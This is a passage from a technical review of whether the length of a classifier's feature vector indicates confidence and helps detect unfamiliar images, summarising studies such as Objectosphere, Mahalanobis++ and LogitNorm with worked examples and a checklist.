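| Loss | Error before fitting | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| Cosine loss | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| Loss that uses the norm as certainty | 7.9% | 8.0% |

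Using the norm in the loss greatly reduced the error when no held-out images were available. With held-out images, an ordinary classifier with a fitted temperature was better calibrated, though slightly less accurate (69.2% compared with 69.9%).

A conversion fitted on one dataset may also fail on another. A short vector can come from a blurred photograph of a familiar object, which the network may still recognise, or from a sharp photograph of an unknown object, for which it has no correct class. The accuracy assigned to short vectors therefore depends on how common each case was among the fitting images. In the URL benchmark, most networks ranked their errors on ImageNet well, with an AUROC above 0.7, but this hardly predicted how well they ranked errors on new datasets (rank correlation 0.09).

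## Are feature vectors shorter for unfamiliar inputs?

Ordinary classifiers also tend to give shorter feature vectors to objects from classes they never saw, although cross-entropy training doesn't directly constrain the vectors' length. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits of MNIST and tested it on images from outside those classes, such as characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The feature vectors had an average norm of 94.9 for the digits and 32.3 for the unknown images.

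The two groups still overlap, with standard deviations of 27.5 and 18.5. If both sets of norms were normally distributed, a threshold of about 50 would accept 95% of the digits and about 17% of the unknown images. *T2FNorm* (2023), which trains networks with normalized features, measures separability by the ratio of the average norms, but this ratio ignores their spread.

Softmax confidence worked much less well on Devanagari. When Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold to accept 1% of the characters, the network recognised only 7.8% of the digits. By the same rough calculation, a threshold on the norm would have kept about three quarters of them. Saturation is a likely reason for the difference. Once a vector is long enough for its softmax confidence to be close to 1, extra length hardly changes that confidence, so softmax confidence can't separate a norm of 40 from one of 90.

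The gap in norm also appears when known and new classes come from the same image collection. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, report that Vaze and colleagues (2021) trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the four new classes had much shorter feature vectors, and differences in resolution or image processing can't explain this. Vaze and colleagues also found that the maximum logit, the highest raw class score, detected new classes about as well as more elaborate methods if the classifier was well trained.

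In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain why the feature vectors of unfamiliar inputs stay close together. Before training, the vectors of all images are close to a single point. Training mainly moves the vectors of images that resemble the training images, so those of unfamiliar images remain near that point.

This account predicts that the feature vectors of unfamiliar inputs lie close to the starting point, whereas the norm measures distance from zero. The two distances are similar only if the starting point is close to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the starting point from images of random noise and use the distance from it as their score. In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, the images closest to this point showed objects other than faces, those farther away were poor photographs of faces,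 and the farthest were good ones.

### Training on examples of unknowns

Dhamija and colleagues enlarged the gap by also training on images that belong to none of the classes. For the digit network, they used handwritten letters. The loss for digits is still the ordinary cross-entropy. For a letter, the loss is the average of −ln p_k over all ten digit classes, which is lowest when every class has a probability of 0.1.

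In a network without biases, a feature vector of length zero achieves this, because all its logits are zero. But a long vector at right angles to every class weight would do equally well. The researchers' second loss, Objectosphere, rules this out with a penalty on length:

- λ × max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)² for an image from a known class
- λ × ‖z‖² for an image from none of the classes

Here ξ is the smallest norm that known images can have without a penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If ξ is 50, a digit with a norm of 40 adds 100λ to the loss and a digit with a norm of 60 adds nothing, while a letter with a norm of 10 adds 100λ. Dhamija and colleagues prove that the zero vector is then the only minimum for a letter. Their 2018 results were as follows:

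| Training | Average norm, digits | Average norm, unknown images | Digits recognised when the system accepts 1% of Devanagari characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on digits only | 94.9 | 32.3 | 7.8% |
| Equal probabilities for letters | 50.1 | 1.5 | 95.8% |
| Objectosphere | 76.8 | 2.2 | 96.6% |

Training for equal probabilities, without any explicit penalty on length, raised the ratio of the average norms from about 3 to 33. Objectosphere raised it only slightly further, to 35.

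The gains were smaller on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as examples of unknowns, and tested it with the other half. With the threshold set to accept 1% of the unknown images, the network recognised 23.4% of the CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 36.0% after Objectosphere training. Multiplying the Objectosphere network's softmax confidence by the feature norm raised this to 43.3%. The network was the same, so this last gain is direct evidence that the norm held information the softmax confidence lacked.

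The choice of unknowns used in training also matters. Training the digit network with letters as unknowns helped it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it with the photographs didn't help it reject letters. Letters look much more like digits than the photographs do, so the network has to learn a finer distinction to reject them.

*Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) applied the method to surveillance of known and unknown people. Ordinary cross-entropy training gave short vectors to only about half of the unknown faces, and Objectosphere reduced the overlap in length between known and unknown faces. This shows that a network can learn to encode familiarity in the norm, as MagFace showed for image quality, but it doesn't show that networks do so by default.

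### Choosing a block

The vector just before the classifier is not always the best place to measure the norm. Convolutional networks process an image in a series of blocks, each of which produces a feature map, a stack of grids that record where particular patterns occur. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, choose a block in four steps:

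1. For each block, set the negative entries in the feature map to zero, compute the Euclidean norm of each grid, and average these norms. The result is the block's feature norm.
2. Cut every training image into nine tiles and shuffle them. The scrambled image keeps most of its colours and textures but loses the object.
3. Divide the feature norm of each real image by that of its scrambled version, and average this ratio over the training set.
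4. Select the block with the highest average ratio. An image whose feature norm in this block falls below a threshold counts as OOD.

The procedure needs no retraining and no real OOD images. Yu and colleagues compared it with five other methods that work on trained networks, using six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95:

| Training set and network | Selected block | Feature norm | Best other method |
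|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Second to last | 25.67% | 29.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | Second to last | 13.53% | 28.65% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Third to last | 39.34% | 46.46% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Second to last | 35.45% | 31.43% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Last | 27.55% | 53.53% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | Last | 35.64% | 49.39% |

The feature norm had the lowest average error in five of the six networks, but its results varied widely between datasets. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it wrongly accepted 7.13% of house-number images, compared with 25.95% for the best other method. For scene photographs from Places365, it wrongly accepted 62.54%, compared with 43.67% for the best other method.

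Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity. Early blocks respond to edges, so finely detailed images activate them more strongly than plain ones. Photographs of house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, while photographs of scenes are about as complex. Some of the method's success may therefore come from detecting plain images rather than unfamiliar objects.

In the last block, the feature norm of out-of-distribution images can be nearly as large as that of known images. Images of house numbers, for example, had low norms in every block of the CIFAR-10 networks except the last. One reason may be that training with cross-entropy directly encourages long vectors at the end of the network, where their length increases softmax confidence.

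Yu and colleagues also blame batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the training data. They argue that it can produce large values for unfamiliar images, which a ResNet block then adds to its input. When they moved batch normalization to the start of each block in ResNet-18, FPR95 fell from 25.67% to 21.03% on average and from 62.54% to 49.30% on Places365, but rose from 31.18% to 36.89% on images of textures. The last block isn't always a poor choice, however, since the procedure selected it for VGG16 and MobileNetV3.

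### A classifier hidden in the layer

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the feature norm is a kind of classifier confidence. The paper uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, rather than the Euclidean norm. Many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and in these networks the L1 norm is the sum of the entries.

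In a plain network with ReLU functions and no biases, each unit in the later layers is either on for a particular image, and passes its value along unchanged, or off. For that image, the later layers therefore amount to one matrix that multiplies the feature vector to give the logits. Park and colleagues replace each positive weight in this matrix with +1 and every other weight with −1, which defines a simpler classifier "hidden" in the layer.

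Suppose a dog photograph has the feature vector (3, 0, 2, 1). If the hidden weights for "dog" are (+1, −1, +1, +1), the hidden logit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which equals the L1 norm. If the weights for "cat" are (−1, +1, +1, −1), its hidden logit is −3 + 2 − 1 = −2. No hidden logit can exceed the L1 norm, and a class reaches it only if its weight is +1 for every active unit.

Park and colleagues prove that the L1 norm approaches the winning hidden logit if training aligns the weights with the active units in this way. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between the two shrank during training.

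The theorem doesn't fully explain why unfamiliar images have short vectors. If an unfamiliar image had the same feature vector but the winning class's weights were (+1, −1, −1, −1), its hidden logit would be 0, but its L1 norm would still be 6. Low hidden confidence implies a short vector only if the weights and active units are roughly aligned. Park and colleagues also base their claim that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs on earlier theory, which holds only under certain conditions.

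Their experiments with labels tell us more about where the gap comes from. They trained a ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of labels:

| Labels | Separates OOD images from training images? | Works for new CIFAR-10 images? |
|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image and its altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, without alterations | Yes | No |
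| Random labels, two classes | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | No |

The norm separated training images from OOD images only when the network had learned to tell the training images apart, though the labels could be meaningless. This separation extended to new CIFAR-10 images only when images with the same label were related. A network that only memorises its training images can therefore have long vectors for those images but not for similar new ones.

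### Counting the units that are switched off

Park and colleagues observed that known images leave more units inactive than OOD images do. The L1 norm doesn't capture this difference, because an inactive unit adds zero whether or not it should be inactive. Their negative-aware norm divides the L1 norm by the number of active units, which gives the average activation of those units.

For example, a known image might activate 100 units at a strength of 2, and an unfamiliar one 200 units at a strength of 1. Both have an L1 norm of 200, but their negative-aware norms are 2 and 1. The correction made a very large difference on ImageNet in 2023:

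| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 57.99% | 95.22% | 92.40% | 43.00% |
| Negative-aware norm | 92.32% | 31.59% | 94.90% | 30.10% |

Random scores would produce an FPR95 of 95%, so the L1 norm was almost useless on ImageNet. The Euclidean norm might still be useful, because it gives more weight to strong activations. In the example, the Euclidean norms are 20 and about 14, even though the L1 norms are equal.

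The best other method on ImageNet had an average FPR95 of 37.04%. But on images of textures, the negative-aware norm had an FPR95 of 43.46%, while a method based on distances to clusters of training features reached 11.63%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the fact that classifiers can be overconfident on images very unlike the training data. Dividing the cluster distance by the negative-aware norm lowered the average FPR95 to 27.51%, so the two scores capture partly different information. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports models that violate the basic assumption behind norm-based detectors, including the negative-aware norm.

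### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that logit-based novelty detectors succeed mainly because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on dogs and cats learns features such as fur and muzzles, but nothing in its training requires one for bicycle pedals. Few of its features would respond to a bicycle, so the feature vector would be short.

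Dietterich and Guyer counted the features whose activation exceeded 1 in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of new classes had about six. The difference held at all but the lowest thresholds. This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that out-of-distribution images activate more units, but both results are possible if unfamiliar images produce many weak activations and few strong ones.

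In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs in which the outline of each object was known. They blurred the object and recorded which features changed, to identify the features that depend on the object rather than the background. Among photographs of new classes, the one with the lowest maximum logit was about 7.5 below the usual level for its predicted class, and 6.2 of this came from weaker activation of features that normally count in favour of that class. Across 857 photographs of new classes, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit.

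The hypothesis makes specific predictions about which images a detector will confuse. Suppose that a network recognises dogs by four features (fur, legs, muzzle and ears), that each has an activation of 3 when present, and that the class weight is 0.5 for each:

| Image | Feature vector | Norm | Logit for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Wolf, a new class with all four features | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
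| New animal with only the first two features | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 4.2 | 3 |
| Dog with its head hidden | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 4.2 | 3 |
| Bicycle | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dog beside a bicycle | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 6 |

The detector rejects the bicycle but accepts the wolf. The dog with its head hidden and the new animal with two familiar features have identical vectors, so no score that uses only this vector can separate them, whether it uses the norm, the angle or both. The detector also fails to reject the bicycle if there is a dog in the same photograph.

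Evidence supports the predictions about shared and hidden features. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls the problem with shared features the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer tested the prediction about hidden features by comparing known objects with new ones, before and after blurring the known objects. Blurring lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance, but the detector was fairly weak even without the blur.

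Their other two predictions are less decisive. They expected the maximum logit to detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis method, which considers all features rather than those relevant to a class. On CIFAR-10 it did, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.60. But the Mahalanobis method could also do worse because short vectors lie near the centre of the feature space, not far from the clusters of known classes. In Park and colleagues' tests, it was much better than the maximum logit at detecting textures, with an FPR95 of 15.02% against 42.25%.

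Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that training on additional classes would improve detection by giving the network more informative features. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.76 to 0.89. This fits the hypothesis, although more varied training data could improve detection for other reasons.

### The norm inside maximum-logit and energy scores

With class weights of norm 1 and no biases, the maximum logit is

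‖z‖ × max_k cos θ_k

If the largest cosine is positive, doubling the norm doubles the score. The energy score, another common OOD score, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits:

ln Σ_k exp(‖z‖ cos θ_k)

This sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times that term, where K is the number of classes. The energy score therefore lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. If one class clearly wins and the vector is long, the two scores are almost equal. The three vectors from the opening example show how they differ from softmax confidence:

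| Norm | Cosines (dog, cat, horse) | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.62 | 5.0 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.99 | 8.0 | 8.01 |

Unlike softmax confidence, the maximum logit and energy score separate the first two vectors, because they also depend on the overall level of the logits, which rises with the norm. But a high value can come from either a long vector or a small angle.

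The simplest test is to use the norm and the angle as separate scores. Zhu and He (2024) did something similar in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, with resized TinyImageNet photographs as the out-of-distribution images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 94.88% with the norm and 96.59% with the angle. For one trained on CIFAR-100, it was 76.90% with the norm and 93.31% with the angle.

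This comparison of angle and norm isn't clean. The angle was measured between the last convolutional features and the subspace that the next layer uses, not between a feature vector and a class weight. The norm was measured on that next layer's output, and the loss constrained it by pulling the output towards fixed points.

A more direct test changes the norm and keeps the angle. Yu and colleagues replaced the norm of the last block in the logits with the norm of the selected block, and measured the average FPR95 of the energy score on the CIFAR-10 benchmark:

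| Network | Original energy score | Energy score with replaced norm | Selected block's norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.66% | 17.59% | 25.67% |
| WideResNet-28 | 28.65% | 24.01% | 13.53% |
| VGG11 | 46.46% | 35.42% | 39.34% |

Replacing the norm improved the score in all three networks, so the original norm had been limiting it. Combining the new norm with the angles worked better than the new norm alone in ResNet-18 and VGG11, but worse in WideResNet-28.

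*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates how common a feature vector is among the training data. Normalizing the vectors first, which removes differences in norm, strongly improved the detection of images very unlike CIFAR-10, so direction alone can indicate familiarity. The estimates from normalized vectors also correlated with the original norms. Norm-based detectors may therefore work partly because long vectors tend to have familiar directions. Comparing known and OOD images of equal norm would show how much the direction adds.

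*GHOST* (2025), co-written by two of the researchers behind Objectosphere, compares each logit with its usual mean and spread to reduce the influence of the feature norm.

Scores that detect unfamiliar inputs well are not necessarily good at identifying mistakes. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, a 2024 paper on what OOD detectors detect, no modern detector beats softmax confidence on benchmarks for finding a classifier's errors. This may be because softmax confidence depends on the differences between logits, while the maximum logit and energy score can be high even when two classes are nearly tied. For the second vector in the example with cosines, both scores are fairly high although "dog" and "cat" are nearly tied.

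## When does the norm mislead?

In many ImageNet networks, photographs of unknown objects have longer feature vectors than photographs of the known classes, the opposite of what norm-based detectors assume. Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein report this in *Mahalanobis++* (2025). Their main experiment tests a different detector, the Mahalanobis distance, which found unfamiliar images better in 41 of 44 networks when they first divided each feature vector by its norm.

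### How varying norms break the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector z lies from the average vector μ of a training class, relative to the usual spread:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. A deviation of 3 adds 36 to d² along a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 where it is 6. The detector estimates one Σ for all classes, finds the nearest class, and rejects the image if the distance to that class is too large.

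The method assumes that the vectors of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Under these assumptions, norms vary little. Müller and Hein prove that they cluster around the square root of the sum of the total variance and the squared norm of the class average. Suppose a network has 1,024 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and every class average has norm 20. The typical norm is then √(1,024 + 400), or 37.7, and about 95% of images have norms between 36 and 39.

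In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, feature norms varied widely both between and within classes. A single covariance matrix shared by all classes fits such features badly. If norms vary by the same percentage in every class, classes with larger norms have a larger spread, so the shared matrix is too narrow for them and too wide for classes with smaller norms.

The detector also tends to accept short vectors, whatever they represent. In the example, an average training image has a squared distance of 1,024, and a threshold of about 1,100 accepts 95% of known images. Now take an unfamiliar image whose vector is at right angles to every class average:

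| Norm of the unfamiliar vector | Squared distance to the nearest class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | Accept |
| 18.9 | 756 | Accept |
| 37.7 | 1,824 | Reject |
| 75.5 | 6,096 | Reject |

The zero vector looks more typical than a training image because it deviates from the class average in only one direction, while a training image deviates a little in each of the 1,024.

Müller and Hein rescaled SwinV2-B's feature vectors for images from NINCO, a set of photographs that contains no ImageNet classes. Halving the vectors' lengths made the detector accept every image, and doubling them made it reject every image.

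Their remedy is to normalize all training and test vectors before computing the class averages, the covariance and the distances. This lowered the FPR95 of SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The next table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for some of the 44 networks, along with two scores computed from the logits:

| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized |
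|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 43.4% | 35.5% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.7% | 40.1% | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, without this pretraining | 61.4% | 90.9% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 95.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" | 46.5% | 33.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg2" | 55.3% | 45.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 53.0% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

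Normalization helped all the networks except this ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image alterations and regularization. In the augreg networks, norms varied little and the features were close to normally distributed, so normalization had little to correct.

The augreg2 network started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg one, but its final training on ImageNet used a different learning rate and different image alterations. Its accuracy was slightly higher (85.1% versus 84.5%), but its norms varied widely, and the raw Mahalanobis distance worked much worse. A change in the last stage of training can therefore alter how the norm behaves without a drop in accuracy to reveal it.

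### A misused signal is still a signal

The norm may carry information about familiarity even if detection improves after normalization. The Mahalanobis distance could be using the norm badly, as it clearly does for images of a single colour.

A plain black or blue image has few patterns for a network to respond to, so it often produces weak activations and a short feature vector. Müller and Hein tested a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. They counted a test as failed if the detector wrongly accepted at least 10% of the images. With raw vectors, the detector failed 5 tests on ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP-based network, but with normalized vectors it passed every test on all three.

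A detector that rejects short vectors would have caught many of these images, even though the same short lengths made the Mahalanobis distance misleading. But a short vector doesn't indicate uncertainty in every sense, since a plain blue image can have one without being blurred or ambiguous between a dog and a cat.

Photographs of unknown objects are a more serious problem for the norm. In the appendix to *Mahalanobis++*, NINCO photographs tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet photographs, in networks with and without pretraining on larger collections. In SwinV2-B, however, many NINCO images had comparatively short vectors. Noise images had fairly short vectors in most networks. A rule that accepts long vectors could therefore reject noise while ranking many unknown objects above known ones.

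Müller and Hein think that earlier findings of shorter vectors for OOD images came mostly from simple networks and very long training. They suggest that detectors such as the negative-aware norm may need special training to work. Longer Euclidean norms for OOD images don't prove this, because the negative-aware norm also depends on how many units are active.

The energy scores in the table also show that a score rewarding high logits can be useful in one ImageNet network and useless in another. The energy score, which usually rises with the feature norm, did better than softmax confidence in SwinV2-B but much worse in ConvNeXt-B without the extra pretraining. In ResNet-50, it did slightly worse than chance. The angles also affect the score, so the norm may not be the only cause of these differences.

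### When a clear photograph looks atypical

Detectors other than the Mahalanobis distance can also misclassify long feature vectors. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates the density of training vectors with a normalizing flow, a network that converts feature vectors into a standard bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps. The detector rejects vectors from regions where the estimated density is low.

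Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, who ran the study, point out that a perfect photograph of a cat could count as OOD because its norm is unusually high. Few training images have such long vectors, so the density there is low, even if the vector's direction is typical of cats. They compared flows trained on raw and normalized vectors from two ImageNet networks. The table gives the AUROC:

| Network | OOD images | Raw vectors | Normalized vectors |
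|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 86.95% | 98.20% |
| ResNet-50 | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 49.78% | 81.75% |
| ResNet-50 | Scenes (Places) | 58.89% | 72.46% |
| Swin-T | Textures | 87.87% | 92.94% |
| Swin-T | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 89.27% | 92.15% |
| Swin-T | Scenes (Places) | 79.56% | 77.02% |

With unnormalized ResNet-50 vectors, the flow couldn't tell the plants and animals apart from ImageNet images at all. With Swin-T, a small transformer, normalization made less difference and slightly reduced performance on scenes.

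The same study contains evidence that the norm is informative, even in a network where including it made the density estimate worse. In the study's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy, the original norm and the density estimated from normalized vectors all rose together, although the flow that estimated the density had seen neither the norms nor the class labels. Density estimated from raw vectors was unrelated to either norm or accuracy.

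### Scaling an input without adding evidence

A feature vector can also grow because the numbers that represent the image get larger. Consider a tiny network without biases that receives two pixels. One unit computes five times their difference and another computes five times their sum, each followed by a ReLU. The logit for class A is the second unit's value and the logit for class B is the first unit's:

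| Pixels | Feature vector | Norm | Logits (A, B) | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2 | (1, 3) | 3.2 | 3, 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.8, 0.4 | (2, 6) | 6.3 | 6, 2 | 0.98 |

Doubling the pixel values doubles the norm and raises the confidence. But in both images one pixel is twice as bright as the other, so the second image contains no new evidence for class A. Every ReLU network without biases behaves this way, however many layers it has.

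Engineers commonly subtract an average pixel value from a photograph before passing it to a network, so doubling the contrast around that average doubles every input value. Doubling a finished photograph's contrast in a photo editor recovers no detail, because any noise doubles too.

Real networks follow the rule only roughly. Most have biases, and pixel values can't go beyond black and white. Transformers also use layer normalization, which rescales vectors inside the network and can cancel much of the effect of a change in contrast. The effect of contrast on the norm therefore has to be measured in each network. It could also account for part of the link between norm and image quality in face networks, because Kim and colleagues count contrast as an aspect of quality.

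Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a related result for networks with biases. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and there are only finitely many of them. From then on, the logit of class k is

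α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The constants a_k soon stop mattering. Suppose the logits of two classes are 0.5α and 0.3α + 1. The second class wins at a factor of 1, with a confidence of 0.69. At 10 the first class wins with 0.73, and at 50 its confidence is 0.9999.

For almost every input, the confidence approaches 1 as the factor grows. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't stop the confidence from approaching 1, because a larger factor makes up for it. The theorem is about softmax confidence, but it implies that the feature norm also grows without limit, because the weights of the final layer are fixed and the gap between two logits can't grow without limit unless the norm does.

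The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are limited to a range such as 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers.

In a second test, the scaled images were clipped back to the valid range, and each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. Clipping also changes an image's pattern, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a noise image reach the maximum.

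### Inputs optimised for high confidence

Noise can produce high confidence without being scaled up if someone adjusts it to suit the network. Hein and colleagues changed each value in a noise image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the changes that increased softmax confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on the noise rose from 0.825 to 1.000, compared with 0.949 on real test photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise. Using confidence to tell photographs from the adjusted noise gave an AUROC of 0.035, which means the network was almost always more confident about the noise.

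Training the network to give low confidence on such images reduced its average confidence on them to 0.112 without increasing its error on real photographs. Scaling could still push the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

These experiments didn't measure the feature norm, and the optimised noise could have gained confidence through longer vectors, smaller angles or both. The norm is no safer in principle, because an attacker can also try to increase it by changing the input. We therefore can't infer from evidence on ordinary photographs how a norm threshold would perform against someone trying to pass it.

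### Long vectors on empty background

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a few patch tokens in large transformers have very large norms. In the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised network, most patch norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. Many of these high-norm tokens belonged to patches of uniform background that looked much like their neighbours.

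If length marked certainty about a patch's content, these vectors should describe their patches well. Darcet and colleagues tested this by training simple linear models on single tokens:

| Task | Ordinary patch token | Long patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Identify the aircraft model in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
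| Identify the car model in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The long vectors held less information about their own patches and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store this global information. When they trained networks with extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the long patch vectors disappeared. ImageNet accuracy with DINOv2 features rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

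Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in a CLIP-type network to fewer than ten units in one layer. They could move the long vectors to any place in the image by copying the strongest activations of such units to another patch and setting them to zero elsewhere. Moving the vectors to an extra token outside the image left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%, while setting the activations to zero without moving them lowered accuracy by about 20%. The network therefore needs the long vectors, but not on particular patches. Under normal conditions, the image content still influences where they appear, since these units mostly respond to uniform areas.

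The storage explanation doesn't hold for all transformers. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more networks, treating the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each network as outliers. They confirmed the main results for DINOv2 but also found outliers in small networks, whereas Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the larger versions of DINOv2.

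The long vectors had other roles in two transformers that process images at several resolutions. In Swin-S, they were better than ordinary vectors at reconstructing pixels but worse at predicting position. In PVT-b2, they predicted position perfectly but identified the image's class less often than ordinary vectors (63.5% compared with 69.3%). The perfect score might only mean that long vectors always occur in the same few places. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the cause of the increased norms is still unknown.

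These are norms of single patches, measured before the network's last layer normalization, so they don't contradict results on whole-image embedding norms. But they show that the longest vectors in a network don't always indicate the highest confidence.

### Checks before trusting a norm

Whether the norm is a usable measure of confidence in a given network can be tested with a modest set of labelled images:

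1. Fix which vector to measure, including the layer, whether it represents a patch or the whole image, and whether it comes before or after layer normalization.
2. Compare the average norms of the classes. If they differ widely, a single threshold may reject most images of one class and almost none of another, so each norm needs to be judged relative to its predicted class.
3. Among images with similar softmax confidence, test whether the norm still predicts errors. Look at the whole range of norms, because the relation can reverse at the top, as it did with face utility in the FunFace study.
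4. Measure the norms of several kinds of unfamiliar input separately, at least photographs of new classes, textures, noise and plain colours. An average over all of them can hide the fact that some have longer vectors than known images and others shorter ones.
5. Raise and lower the contrast of the labelled images. If the norm changes while accuracy stays the same, part of the norm measures contrast. Then blur the images and check whether norm and accuracy fall together.
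6. Run the intended detector on raw vectors, on normalized vectors, and on normalized vectors with the norm as a separate score. If the second version beats the first, the detector was misusing the norm. If the third beats the second, the norm adds information.
7. Repeat the checks after any further training, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

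## Why does fixing the logit norm in training reduce overconfidence?

Training can also make a network's norms more informative. LogitNorm, a training method proposed by Wei and colleagues in 2022, gives every logit vector the same length inside the loss, so the network can't lower the loss by making its logits larger. After training, the network classifies new images using its raw logits, whose lengths vary. Unfamiliar images tend to get much shorter logit vectors than familiar ones, and therefore low softmax confidence.

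### The LogitNorm loss

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the norm of an image's logits keeps growing after the network has learned to classify the image, because a larger norm still lowers the loss. Wei and colleagues tracked the average logit norm of a CIFAR-10 classifier during training and found that it rose both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which the network never trained on. This growth pushes softmax confidence towards 1 for both groups without changing any prediction.

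LogitNorm divides the logit vector f by its norm and by a temperature t before the softmax. For an image with label y, the loss is

L = −ln [ e^(f_y / (t‖f‖)) / Σ_i e^(f_i / (t‖f‖)) ]

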